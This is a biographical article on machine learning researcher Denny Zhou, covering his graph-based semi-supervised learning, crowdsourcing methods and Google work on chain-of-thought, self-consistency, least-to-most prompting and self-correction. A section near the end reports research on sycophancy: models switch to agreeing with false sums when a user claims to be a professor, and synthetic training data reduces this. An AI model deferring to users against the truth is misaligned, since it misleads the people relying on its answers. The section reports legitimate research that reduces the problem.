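# Denny Zhou: a career from machine learning theory to Google's reasoning team and Meta

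## Education, early research and Microsoft, to 2017

Dengyong Zhou (周登勇), better known in English as Denny Zhou, is a machine learning researcher who founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. In 2022, he and his colleagues there published the three papers that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and least-to-most prompting, methods that get the AI systems behind chatbots to work through a problem in steps before answering. On his Google Research profile page from those years, *Denny Zhou*, he described the team's aim as teaching these systems to reason. By 2022 he had been publishing for almost two decades, on learning from partly labelled data, web search, and working out correct answers from people's unreliable responses.

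Zhou published his earlier papers as Dengyong and his later ones as Denny, which can make him look like two researchers. Microsoft's website connects the two names. It lists Denny Zhou as lead author of *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003), which he wrote in Germany as Dengyong, with Bousquet and colleagues. Its page for his talk *Machine Learning Work Shop-Session 4* has Dengyong in the title and "Denny Zhou, Principal Researcher" underneath.

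| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Date uncertain | Doctorate, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| By June 2003 to about 2005 or 2006 | Research scientist, Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
| Around 2006 | NEC Laboratories America, Princeton |
| About 2006 to 2017 | Microsoft, Redmond |
| 2017 to early 2026 | Google (Google Brain, then Google DeepMind) |
| Since early 2026, according to Chinese press reports | Meta |

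The dates of Zhou's early career are less certain than the later ones. Biographical profiles say he earned the doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but his homepage lists no degrees or dates of employment. He was in Tübingen by June 2003, when the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics issued the consistency paper by Zhou and colleagues as a technical report. He worked there in Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department, and Schölkopf co-wrote most of his papers from those years. The department now belongs to a successor institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, whose alumni page for him, *Dengyong Zhou*, gives his title as research scientist.

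It is unclear exactly when Zhou started at NEC Laboratories America or at Microsoft after his time in Tübingen. *Learning with Hypergraphs*, a 2006 NeurIPS paper by Zhou, Huang and Schölkopf, lists his address as NEC Laboratories America in Princeton, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company, but gives a Tübingen email address. According to profiles, he worked at Microsoft for nearly eleven years before joining Google in 2017, so he would have arrived at Microsoft in 2006 too. Both can be true if he stayed at NEC for only some months. He was still issuing technical reports from Tübingen in 2005, and in 2007 he published two papers with Chris Burges of Microsoft Research.

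### Spreading labels over a graph

In Tübingen, Zhou worked on semi-supervised learning, which means training a classifier from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. This is useful for tasks such as sorting web pages, where labelling by hand takes people and money but unlabelled pages are plentiful. To use the unlabelled examples, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues assumed in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* that nearby points probably share a label, and that points in the same cluster or on the same curve probably do too, even when they are far apart.

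Their illustration is a pair of interlocking crescents, the "two moons", with one labelled point on each. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest labelled point, so it mislabels the parts of each moon that lie closer to the other moon's labelled point. The unlabelled points show each moon's shape, so a method that follows them can label every point correctly.

The method starts from a similarity graph, a network that links every pair of points. A matrix W holds the strength of each link:

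W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

This is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points, and σ sets how fast similarity fades. The diagonal of W is zero, so that no point reinforces itself. Next comes a rescaling, S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. In effect this divides each link by the square roots of the total link strength at its two ends. A matrix Y records the known labels, with one row per point, one column per class, a 1 for each known label and 0 everywhere else. The scores F then go through the same update again and again:

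F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1−α)Y

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, a point's new scores combine its neighbours' scores, with weight α, and its own original label, with weight 1−α. Once the scores stop changing, each unlabelled point gets the class in which it scores highest.

The scores always do stop changing. Starting from F(0) = Y, the result after t rounds is (αS)^t Y plus (1−α)(I + αS + … + (αS)^(t−1))Y. The eigenvalues of S lie between −1 and 1 and α is below 1, so the first term dies away, and the sum is a geometric series with a known limit:

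F* = (1−α)(I−αS)^(−1)Y

One can therefore skip the rounds and solve a single system of linear equations.

A chain of four points shows the arithmetic. Link 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, each with weight 1, and label the two ends +1 and −1. (With two classes, a single column of signed scores does the work of two.) The row sums of W are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so in S the outer links have strength 1/√2, about 0.707, and the middle link 0.5. With α = 0.5 the scores run as follows:

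| Round | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.354 | −0.354 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.088 | −0.088 | −0.625 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.199 | −0.199 | −0.531 |
| Limit | 0.556 | 0.157 | −0.157 | −0.556 |

Point 2 ends up positive and point 3 negative, as hoped. Only the sign of a score determines the label, but its size shows how far a label's influence spreads. The inner points' scores are about 28 per cent of the size of those at the ends. This rises to about 47 per cent at α = 0.99, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments.

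They also derived F* by minimising a function with two terms. The first penalises differences in rescaled score between strongly linked points, and the second, with weight μ, penalises departures from the given labels. F* minimises this function when α = 1/(1+μ), so α sets how much to trust the graph relative to the initial labels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 3,874 images of the handwritten digits 1 to 4, labelling between 4 and 50 of them and averaging the results over 100 random draws. It made fewer errors than nearest-neighbour classification and support vector machines, a standard classifier that here learned from the labelled images alone. It also made fewer errors than the most similar existing method, a label-spreading method by Xiaojin Zhu and colleagues. When Zhou and colleagues built the graph from a similarity measure that tolerates one-pixel shifts, the error rate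 was around 1 per cent with 30 labelled images. Results on text were mixed. On 3,970 newsgroup posts about cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey, Zhu's method did very well with four labels, poorly with ten, and somewhat better than Zhou's with many more.

In all these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues gave each method its best parameter settings, because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings from a handful of labels. This is fair to all the methods, but someone with only four labelled examples would not know the right σ and should expect worse results.

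In *Ranking on Data Manifolds*, a companion paper from the same conference, Zhou, Weston and colleagues adapted the method for search. A manifold here is the curved surface along which the data lie, like one of the moons. The paper treats ranking as labelling with positive examples only. The query starts at 1 and everything else at 0, the same update runs, and the final scores give the order. They proved that with no query, the order on a connected, undirected graph matches that of PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, because both then sort points by total link strength. On 5,424 digit images, the method did about as well as ranking by plain distance when the query was a 1, and much better for the digits 2 to 6. In one example where the query was a 2, ranking by distance returned many curlier 2s and a few 3s, while the graph method returned 2s that looked like the query.

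The hypergraph paper, which carries the NEC address, dropped the assumption that each relationship links only two things. A graph that links two articles whenever they share an author cannot show whether one person wrote three linked articles. In a hypergraph an edge can hold any number of points, so each author becomes an edge containing all of that author's articles. Zhou and colleagues defined a random walk that picks an edge containing the current point and then picks a point in that edge. From the walk they obtained a matrix Θ to replace S, and the labelling formula became f = (I−ξΘ)^(−1)y, with ξ in place of α. They also used the matrix to draw maps of data. A map of 100 zoo animals, based on attributes such as hair, eggs and tail, placed the seal and the dolphin between the land mammals and the sea creatures.

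Olivier Bousquet, a co-author of the consistency paper, and Dale Schuurmans, who published with Zhou on graphs in 2006, both later helped write Google's least-to-most prompting paper.

### Search, recommendation and crowds at Microsoft

Zhou's first Microsoft papers applied graph methods to the web. His homepage lists a 2007 paper on detecting link spam (links planted to deceive search engines) and a 2008 paper on suggesting search queries based on how long a random walk takes to reach them.

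Zhou's best-known paper from this period, *Recommender Systems with Social Regularization* (2011), won the Test of Time Award in 2022 from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The award committee noted that it had by far the most citations of any nominee. Zhou was the second of five authors; the lead author, Hao Ma, was based at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where most of the research took place. A common kind of recommender describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by matching the two. Ma and colleagues added a penalty that pulls a user's numbers towards those of the user's friends. They made the pull stronger for friends with similar tastes, because people do not agree with all their friends.

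From 2012 to 2016 his main subject was crowdsourcing. Machine learning needs many labelled examples, which services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk supply from non-experts for pennies each. The simple remedy for their mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority vote, but this treats each item separately and so ignores what a worker's other answers reveal about that worker. An older method, by Dawid and Skene, estimates how often each worker mistakes each class for another, but does not account for some items being harder than others.

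In *Learning from the Wisdom of Crowds by Minimax Entropy* (2012), Zhou, Platt and colleagues modelled workers and items together. For any assumed set of true labels, the method estimates the probability that each worker gives each answer to each item. The expected votes for each class on an item must match the actual votes, and the expected number of times a worker mistakes one class for another must match the number observed. Among the sets of probabilities that meet these constraints, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it assumes the least beyond the counts. Since the true labels are unknown, the method then searches for the labels that make this maximum entropy as small as possible, hence "minimax". The reasoning is that workers' answers should look least random under the correct labels. Zhou and colleagues proved that, if the totals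 in the constraints were exact, the labels with the lowest entropy would also bring the model closest to the workers' true answering probabilities.

This leads to a formula in which the probability that worker i answers k for item j, whose true class is l, is proportional to exp(τ_jk + σ_ikl). The τ terms belong to the item and the σ terms to the worker, and their effects on the odds multiply. In an invented example, a blurry photograph of a Norfolk terrier contributes a factor of 2 towards the wrong answer "Norwich terrier", and a careful worker contributes a factor of 1/4. The odds of a mistake are then 1 to 2, or one chance in three if these are the only two possible answers. For a careless worker with a factor of 1, the odds are 2 to 1. On a clearer photograph both workers' odds fall, but the careless worker's are still four times as high. Zhou and colleagues wanted comparisons between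 workers not to depend on which item they labelled, and they showed that only a formula of this form has that property.

In practice, each item gets only a few labels, so the method requires the totals to match only approximately. It starts from the majority vote, then alternates between fitting the τ and σ terms and revising the labels.

In one of the paper's two experiments, workers sorted 807 photographs of dogs into four breeds. In the other, 177 workers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how relevant 2,665 web pages were to search queries, and the consensus of nine experts served as the correct rating.

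| Accuracy (%) | Dog breeds | Web relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 70.60 | 37.05 |
| Majority vote | 82.09 | 73.07 |
| Dawid and Skene | 84.14 | 83.98 |
| Minimax entropy | 84.63 | 88.05 |

On the dog photographs, the gain over majority vote is two and a half points, and the lead over Dawid and Skene is only about four photographs. The gains on the web data are much larger, at 15 points over majority vote, which cuts the error rate by more than half, and four points over Dawid and Skene. A plausible reason is that the web raters differed so much in skill, so a method that can tell them apart has a lot to gain. Seventeen of them got nothing right, though none of those judged more than seven pages. The busiest rater judged 1,225 pages and was right on 76.73 per cent of them, a higher rate than majority vote achieved overall.

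Zhou worked on the problem for several years. He and Nihar Shah designed payment rules that encourage workers to skip questions they are unsure of, and he worked with Michael Jordan and others on algorithms with provable guarantees. He used majority voting again at Google, applying it to answers sampled from a language model instead of answers from human workers.

By 2017 his publications had shifted towards neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values that a computer tunes on examples. His papers included work on program synthesis and on modelling sequences such as text. His work at Google depends on language models, neural networks that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects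 one, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection can involve chance, so the same question may produce different answers on different tries. Each prediction also depends on the tokens the model has already produced, so any working it writes out before the answer can affect the answer.

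## Google Brain and the start of the reasoning team, 2017 to 2022

Zhou moved from Microsoft to Google in 2017. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, has reported that Google's plan for an AI research centre in China drew him there, along with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who was then a chief scientist at Google Cloud. The timing is consistent with this account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google opens artificial intelligence research center in China* (2017), Google announced the Google AI China Center on 13 December 2017, several months after it began advertising for AI specialists there. In her announcement for Google (2017), Li wrote that she and a colleague, Jia Li, would lead the research and that Google had already hired some top experts. She didn't name them, so QbitAI's account is plausible but unconfirmed. Google disbanded the centre after two years, well before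 Zhou did the work he is known for.

His early papers at Google covered a wide range of topics. Zhou lists MobileBERT (2020) among them, a compact version of Google's text-analysis network BERT for devices such as phones. SpreadsheetCoder (2021) predicts the formula a user wants in a spreadsheet cell from the surrounding table, including its headers. Its first prediction was right about 42.5 per cent of the time, and according to Google Research, SpreadsheetCoder helped 82 per cent more people write formulas in Google Sheets than a rule-based system did.

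Two other projects were closer to Zhou's later work. Neural Logic Machines (2019) are networks that learn logical rules. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues later wrote in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that these networks could train on small arrangements of blocks and then handle larger ones perfectly. In 2020 Zhou, Xinyun Chen and others combined a small conventional program for cutting up and joining sequences with a neural network that selected the program's operations. The combined system got every command right on SCAN, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, but it needed a complicated training procedure. Two years later Zhou returned to SCAN with a method that needed no training.

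### The reasoning team

It is unclear exactly when Zhou founded the reasoning team, since neither his homepage nor his Google profile gives a date. His profile describes it as a team in Google Brain, so it must predate April 2023, when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind. The team was probably at work by January 2022, when the chain-of-thought paper came out, although "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" lists only Google Brain as an affiliation.

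The team aimed to bring machine learning closer to human learning. Zhou and colleagues wrote in the least-to-most paper that people can learn a new task from a few demonstrations, explain their decisions, and solve problems harder than any they have seen. Machine learning systems needed large amounts of labelled data, gave no readable explanations, and usually faced test problems no harder than their training problems. In *LLM Reasoning*, the slides for a talk, Zhou (2024) listed some established approaches to learning, including the semi-supervised and manifold methods he had worked on in Tübingen. He asked whether they let a machine learn from only a few examples, and answered that they lacked reasoning, which allows people to do so.

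Large language models offered a way to try this without designing a new network for each task. The usual way to adapt one was fine-tuning, or training it further on many examples of the task. Few-shot prompting instead places a handful of worked examples in the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. This already worked well for simple questions but did poorly on problems that take several steps.

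### Chain-of-thought prompting

An ordinary few-shot prompt contains questions with their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) inserted a chain of thought, the intermediate steps in plain language, between each question and its answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives the answer as 11. The chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps before the answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

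The model then got a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it followed the example's format, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for GSM8K and three of the four other maths sets they tried. They tested models of several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the network.

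| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

PaLM was Google's largest language model at the time. Its score of 56.9 per cent narrowly beat the previous record of 55 per cent. OpenAI had set that record by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of solved problems and adding a second model to check the answers. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, PaLM scored 94.1 per cent with either prompt.

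The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and the chain of thought often lowered their scores. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only once models reach around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results, it tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

They also tested simpler explanations for the gain. They had the model write a row of dots instead of steps, to see whether producing more tokens before answering was enough. They also put the steps after the answer, to see whether the steps merely helped the model access relevant knowledge. On GSM8K, LaMDA, an earlier Google model, scored 6.5 per cent with the standard prompt and 14.3 with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4 with dots, 6.1 with the steps after the answer, and 5.4 when it wrote only an equation. Equations did help on some easier sets, where the question translates directly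 into one. So on harder problems the gain depended on writing the steps in words before the answer.

The wording of the examples also mattered, though more on some tasks than others. Three co-authors each wrote their own version of the steps, and LaMDA scored between 14.3 and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K with all three. On a task about tracking coin flips, the scores ranged from 71.4 to 99.6 per cent. Two co-authors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

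Written steps also gave Zhou the readable reasons he wanted, at least on the surface. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in all but one or two. One exception was a problem that asks how many of 36 penguins remain after a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was right only because the remaining third is also 12. They found right answers with wrong reasoning much more often on multiple-choice questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being correct.

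"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" left open whether the model was actually reasoning and how much the written steps reveal about the computation behind an answer. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues called chain-of-thought prompting "fully interpretable". That claim goes further than the evidence. The test that put the steps after the answer suggests that the model does use what it writes, but it could also be influenced by things it leaves out.

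### Credit for chain of thought

The idea of having models write out their steps was several years old. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues built a set of 100,000 algebra samples with written explanations and trained a model to write its own before answering. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made GSM8K, a set of math problems with written solutions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on it.

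The closest forerunner came from Google Brain. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write intermediate results, such as the carried digits in a long addition, on a "scratchpad" before the answer. They mostly fine-tuned their models, but also tried prompting alone. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1 per cent of a set of polynomials correctly, against 8.8 per cent when it answered directly. Prompting a model with written steps was therefore not new in 2022 either. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both this paper and the one by Wei and colleagues, which cites all three earlier works.

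The 2022 chain-of-thought paper used intermediate steps written in ordinary sentences instead of the formal steps of sums and computer programs. This allowed the same simple method to work for maths problems, common-sense questions and puzzles with symbols, without further training of the model. The paper also showed that the benefit depends strongly on model size. An independent survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), credits Wei and colleagues with proposing chain-of-thought prompting and describes the scratchpad work as an earlier use of intermediate steps, focused on programs.

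Jason Wei was the first author, the position for the person who did most of the work. On his website, he says only that his work "popularized" chain-of-thought prompting. Zhou was listed last of the nine authors, where machine learning papers usually put the senior researcher, and he and Wei were the two contacts. In the abstract for a later talk, *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou presented chain of thought as one of the key ideas of the team he founded. Both descriptions can be true, but calling Zhou the inventor of the method gives him too much credit.

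### Self-consistency

A single chain of thought can go wrong at any step. In the experiments above, the model always chose the most probable next token, so it had one attempt at each question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the same prompts but generated many chains of thought for each question, choosing tokens partly at random, and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that several correct routes often lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

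Take a question about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? Here are five invented samples:

| Sample | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 − 3 = 13 eggs, and 13 × 2 = 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 left, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 9 |
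| 5 | All the eggs are worth 32, those used are worth 14, and 32 − 14 = 18 | 18 |

Sample 2 leaves out the baking and sample 4 leaves out the price. The vote is three for 18, one for 26 and one for 9, so the method returns 18. In symbols, with m samples and final answers a_1 to a_m, it picks

argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where the term 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The working plays no part in the count. Samples 1, 3 and 5 take different routes and still count as three votes for the same answer.

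Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the scores for the largest PaLM on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 17.9 |
| Chain of thought, one answer | 56.9 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 74.4 |

The first two scores come from the chain-of-thought paper. Wang and colleagues measured 56.5 in their own single-answer run, so the vote added 17.9 points. An OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, gained the same amount and reached 78.0. UL2, a much smaller Google model, only went from 4.1 to 7.3, and on one puzzle it scored zero with both one attempt and 40. Voting picks the most common answer, so it fails when most samples make the same mistake.

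Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the samples that the model rated as more probable. The best version scored 74.1, no better than a plain count, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Zhou's crowdsourcing work, by contrast, had achieved large gains over majority vote by telling good workers from bad ones.

Self-consistency needs no extra training and no second model to check the answers, but generating 40 samples takes roughly 40 times as much computation as generating one. It also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays. Xuezhi Wang was the paper's first author, and Zhou was again the last author and one of two contacts.

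### Least-to-most prompting

The third method, least-to-most prompting, dealt with problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Zhou was the paper's first author and contact. He and his colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where it describes teaching a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts. The method has two stages, each with its own worked examples. The model first splits the problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each solution added to the input for the next.

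A simple case is joining the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the first stage produces the lists "think", "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". The model works out that "think, machine" gives "ke". For the full list it then needs only the last letter of "learning", which it adds to get "keg". With a chain of thought, it starts again from the first word every time. The difference grows with the length of the list, as the scores for code-davinci-002 show:

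| Accuracy (%) | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 17.1 | 60.9 | 62.4 |

With eight examples instead of two, chain of thought still trailed least-to-most prompting, scoring only 38.4 per cent on the 12-word lists. Most least-to-most errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when joining two pieces.

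The most striking result was on SCAN, where a system translates commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump and three looks. In the hardest version, the test commands require longer sequences than any in the training set. With least-to-most prompting, the model translates "look opposite right thrice after walk" by first translating "look opposite right" (turn right twice, then look), then repeating that three times, and finally putting the walk in front. The model got 13 of the long test commands wrong. About half of the errors involved "twice" or "thrice", and in the rest the model treated "after" as "and".

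Earlier systems that specialised in SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues used 14 examples of translation and 8 of splitting commands. However, they chose the 14 to cover the meaning of everything that can appear in a SCAN command, so the model only had to combine known pieces into longer sequences than it had been shown, not discover the rules. Chain-of-thought prompting, with the same 14 translations but no splitting, did no better than the standard prompt.

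Maths problems are harder to break into the right subproblems. On GSM8K the overall gain was only about one and a half points, although on problems with five or more steps the score rose from 39.1 to 45.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed if a person split them up correctly. Examples of how to split up maths problems did not help with common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

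### Google I/O and after

On 11 May 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented chain-of-thought prompting together with PaLM in his keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. He asked how many hours there are in May. The model answered incorrectly after an ordinary example, but after the tennis-ball example with its steps, it answered correctly and showed its working. Pichai named none of the researchers. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022), an explanation published on Google's research blog the same day, was credited to Wei and Zhou. Zhou also received a Google Research Tech Impact Award that year. It was probably for the reasoning work, but he lists the award on his homepage without saying what it was for.

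Models have largely solved GSM8K since 2022. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering, so they write a chain of thought without any example to copy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether it still helps to tell a model to think step by step. They used only that short instruction, not worked examples like those of 2022. For models that already reason by default, it improved accuracy little or not at all and made the answers slower. Other models improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes got questions wrong that they had otherwise answered correctly.

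## The reasoning team inside Google DeepMind, 2023 to early 2026

On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, would lead it. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. According to The Next Web, his first big project was a series of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. According to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*, the two groups had reportedly begun working together on such a project, Gemini, a month before the merger.

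Zhou's team moved into Google DeepMind with the rest of Google Brain. On his homepage, Zhou gave his title there as principal scientist and research director. It is unclear what the team contributed to Gemini. The homepage doesn't mention Gemini, but Zhou seems to have added little to the page after September 2023, before Google released the first version of the model.

The team is easy to confuse with another at Google DeepMind, the Superhuman Reasoning team, which Thang Luong has led since 2024. According to Google Research's page on Luong, his team achieved silver-medal results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and gold in 2025 with the model Gemini Deep Think. Yi Tay, who had written papers with Zhou at Google Brain, says on his website that he helped train that model. The similar team names are no reason to credit Zhou with either result.

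### Self-correction

By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from having models reread their written-out reasoning steps and fix the mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that these gains disappeared when the model had no outside help. Zhou was the last of the seven authors.

The procedure uses three prompts, in which the model answers, reviews its answer, then answers again using the review. In two earlier studies, the researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. Even random guessing would improve under that rule. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with the rule, then dropped it and let the model decide whether to change its answer. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions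 about everyday knowledge.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping when correct | Two reviews, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

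The size of the drop depended on the model and the wording of the review prompt. One prompt told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked the stronger GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its score after two reviews fell by half a point on each set, or one question in 200. The large drop on CommonSenseQA is therefore not typical, but none of the wordings they tried produced a gain.

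They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0 per cent on GSM8K after two rounds, using nine responses in total. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among responses, reached 88.2 per cent with nine. The gain from debate therefore seems to come from having several answers to choose from, not from the criticism.

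Correction does work when the feedback comes from outside the model. Earlier in 2023, Zhou had written a paper with Xinyun Chen and others on models that debug their own programs, where running the code shows whether it works. Huang and colleagues also limited their conclusion to reasoning, since a model may be better at recognizing a rude reply than an incorrect proof.

Huang and colleagues were right to include "yet" in their title. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts their finding, and companies soon began to train models to correct themselves. According to OpenAI, quoted in a University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture (2025), its o1 model learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their result doesn't show whether current models can correct themselves.

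### Sycophancy

A model can also abandon a correct answer to agree with a user's stated opinion. This tendency to agree even when the user is wrong is called sycophancy, and it is the subject of Zhou's most direct work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei, Huang and colleagues measured the problem in Google's PaLM models and tried to train it away. Jerry Wei is not the Jason Wei who led the chain-of-thought paper. Zhou was the fourth of five authors.

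They began with questions that have no correct answer, such as political ones. After instruction tuning, or training to follow instructions, the smallest model repeated the user's view 26 per cent more often. Larger models repeated the user's view more often than smaller ones.

The researchers next asked the models whether they agreed with 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models correctly disagreed almost every time. But when the researchers added a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, all the models tended to switch to agreeing with it.

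To fix this, Jerry Wei and colleagues generated training examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the truth. They turned labelled items from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for example that "this movie is great" does or does not express positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the model had to judge whether the claim was true.

They first asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion and removed the examples it got wrong. A model that can't tell whether a claim is true has only the opinion to go on, and may learn to answer at random. The 62-billion-parameter model scored close to 100 per cent on the false sums despite the professor's opinion when trained with this filter, but behaved erratically without it. The extra training took only 20 minutes to six hours, depending on the model, though the largest needed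 512 chips.

After training, the models matched the user's view on the opinion questions between 4.7 and 10 per cent less often. All but the smallest model now disagreed with the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The training data contained no mathematics, so the effect had carried over to a new kind of task. The smallest model, however, agreed with every false sum.

Every sum in the test is false, so a model that had learned to reject all sums would get a perfect score. Jerry Wei and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, explaining that the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even when the prompt included no user opinion. They also used only one prompt format, and in early trials they found little sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard. A later paper, Libo Wang's *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (2024), also reported less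 sycophancy after training on synthetic data, but it used only 100 questions.

### Reasoning without a prompt

The methods of 2022 all relied on human-written prompts, which made it hard to know how much of the reasoning came from the model and how much from the examples in the prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) removed the examples and changed how the model selects its tokens.

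A model normally answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each, which gave ten responses. One question was about buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price. The greedy answer was $60, and several of the alternatives gave the same figure, but the tenth began "We can calculate", worked through the steps and reached the correct answer of $64.

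A majority vote would have picked 60. To find the good path, Wang and Zhou measured how decisively the model chose each token of the final answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most probable token and the runner-up. Suppose the answer is 64, and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.95 and its runner-up 0.03, then gives "4" 0.90 and its runner-up 0.06. Δ is the average of 0.92 and 0.84, or 0.88. In the real example, Δ was 0.994 for the worked answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the path with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought.

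| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote over 10 samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Highest Δ among 10 first tokens | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Greedy, told to think step by step | 17.5 | 75.1 |
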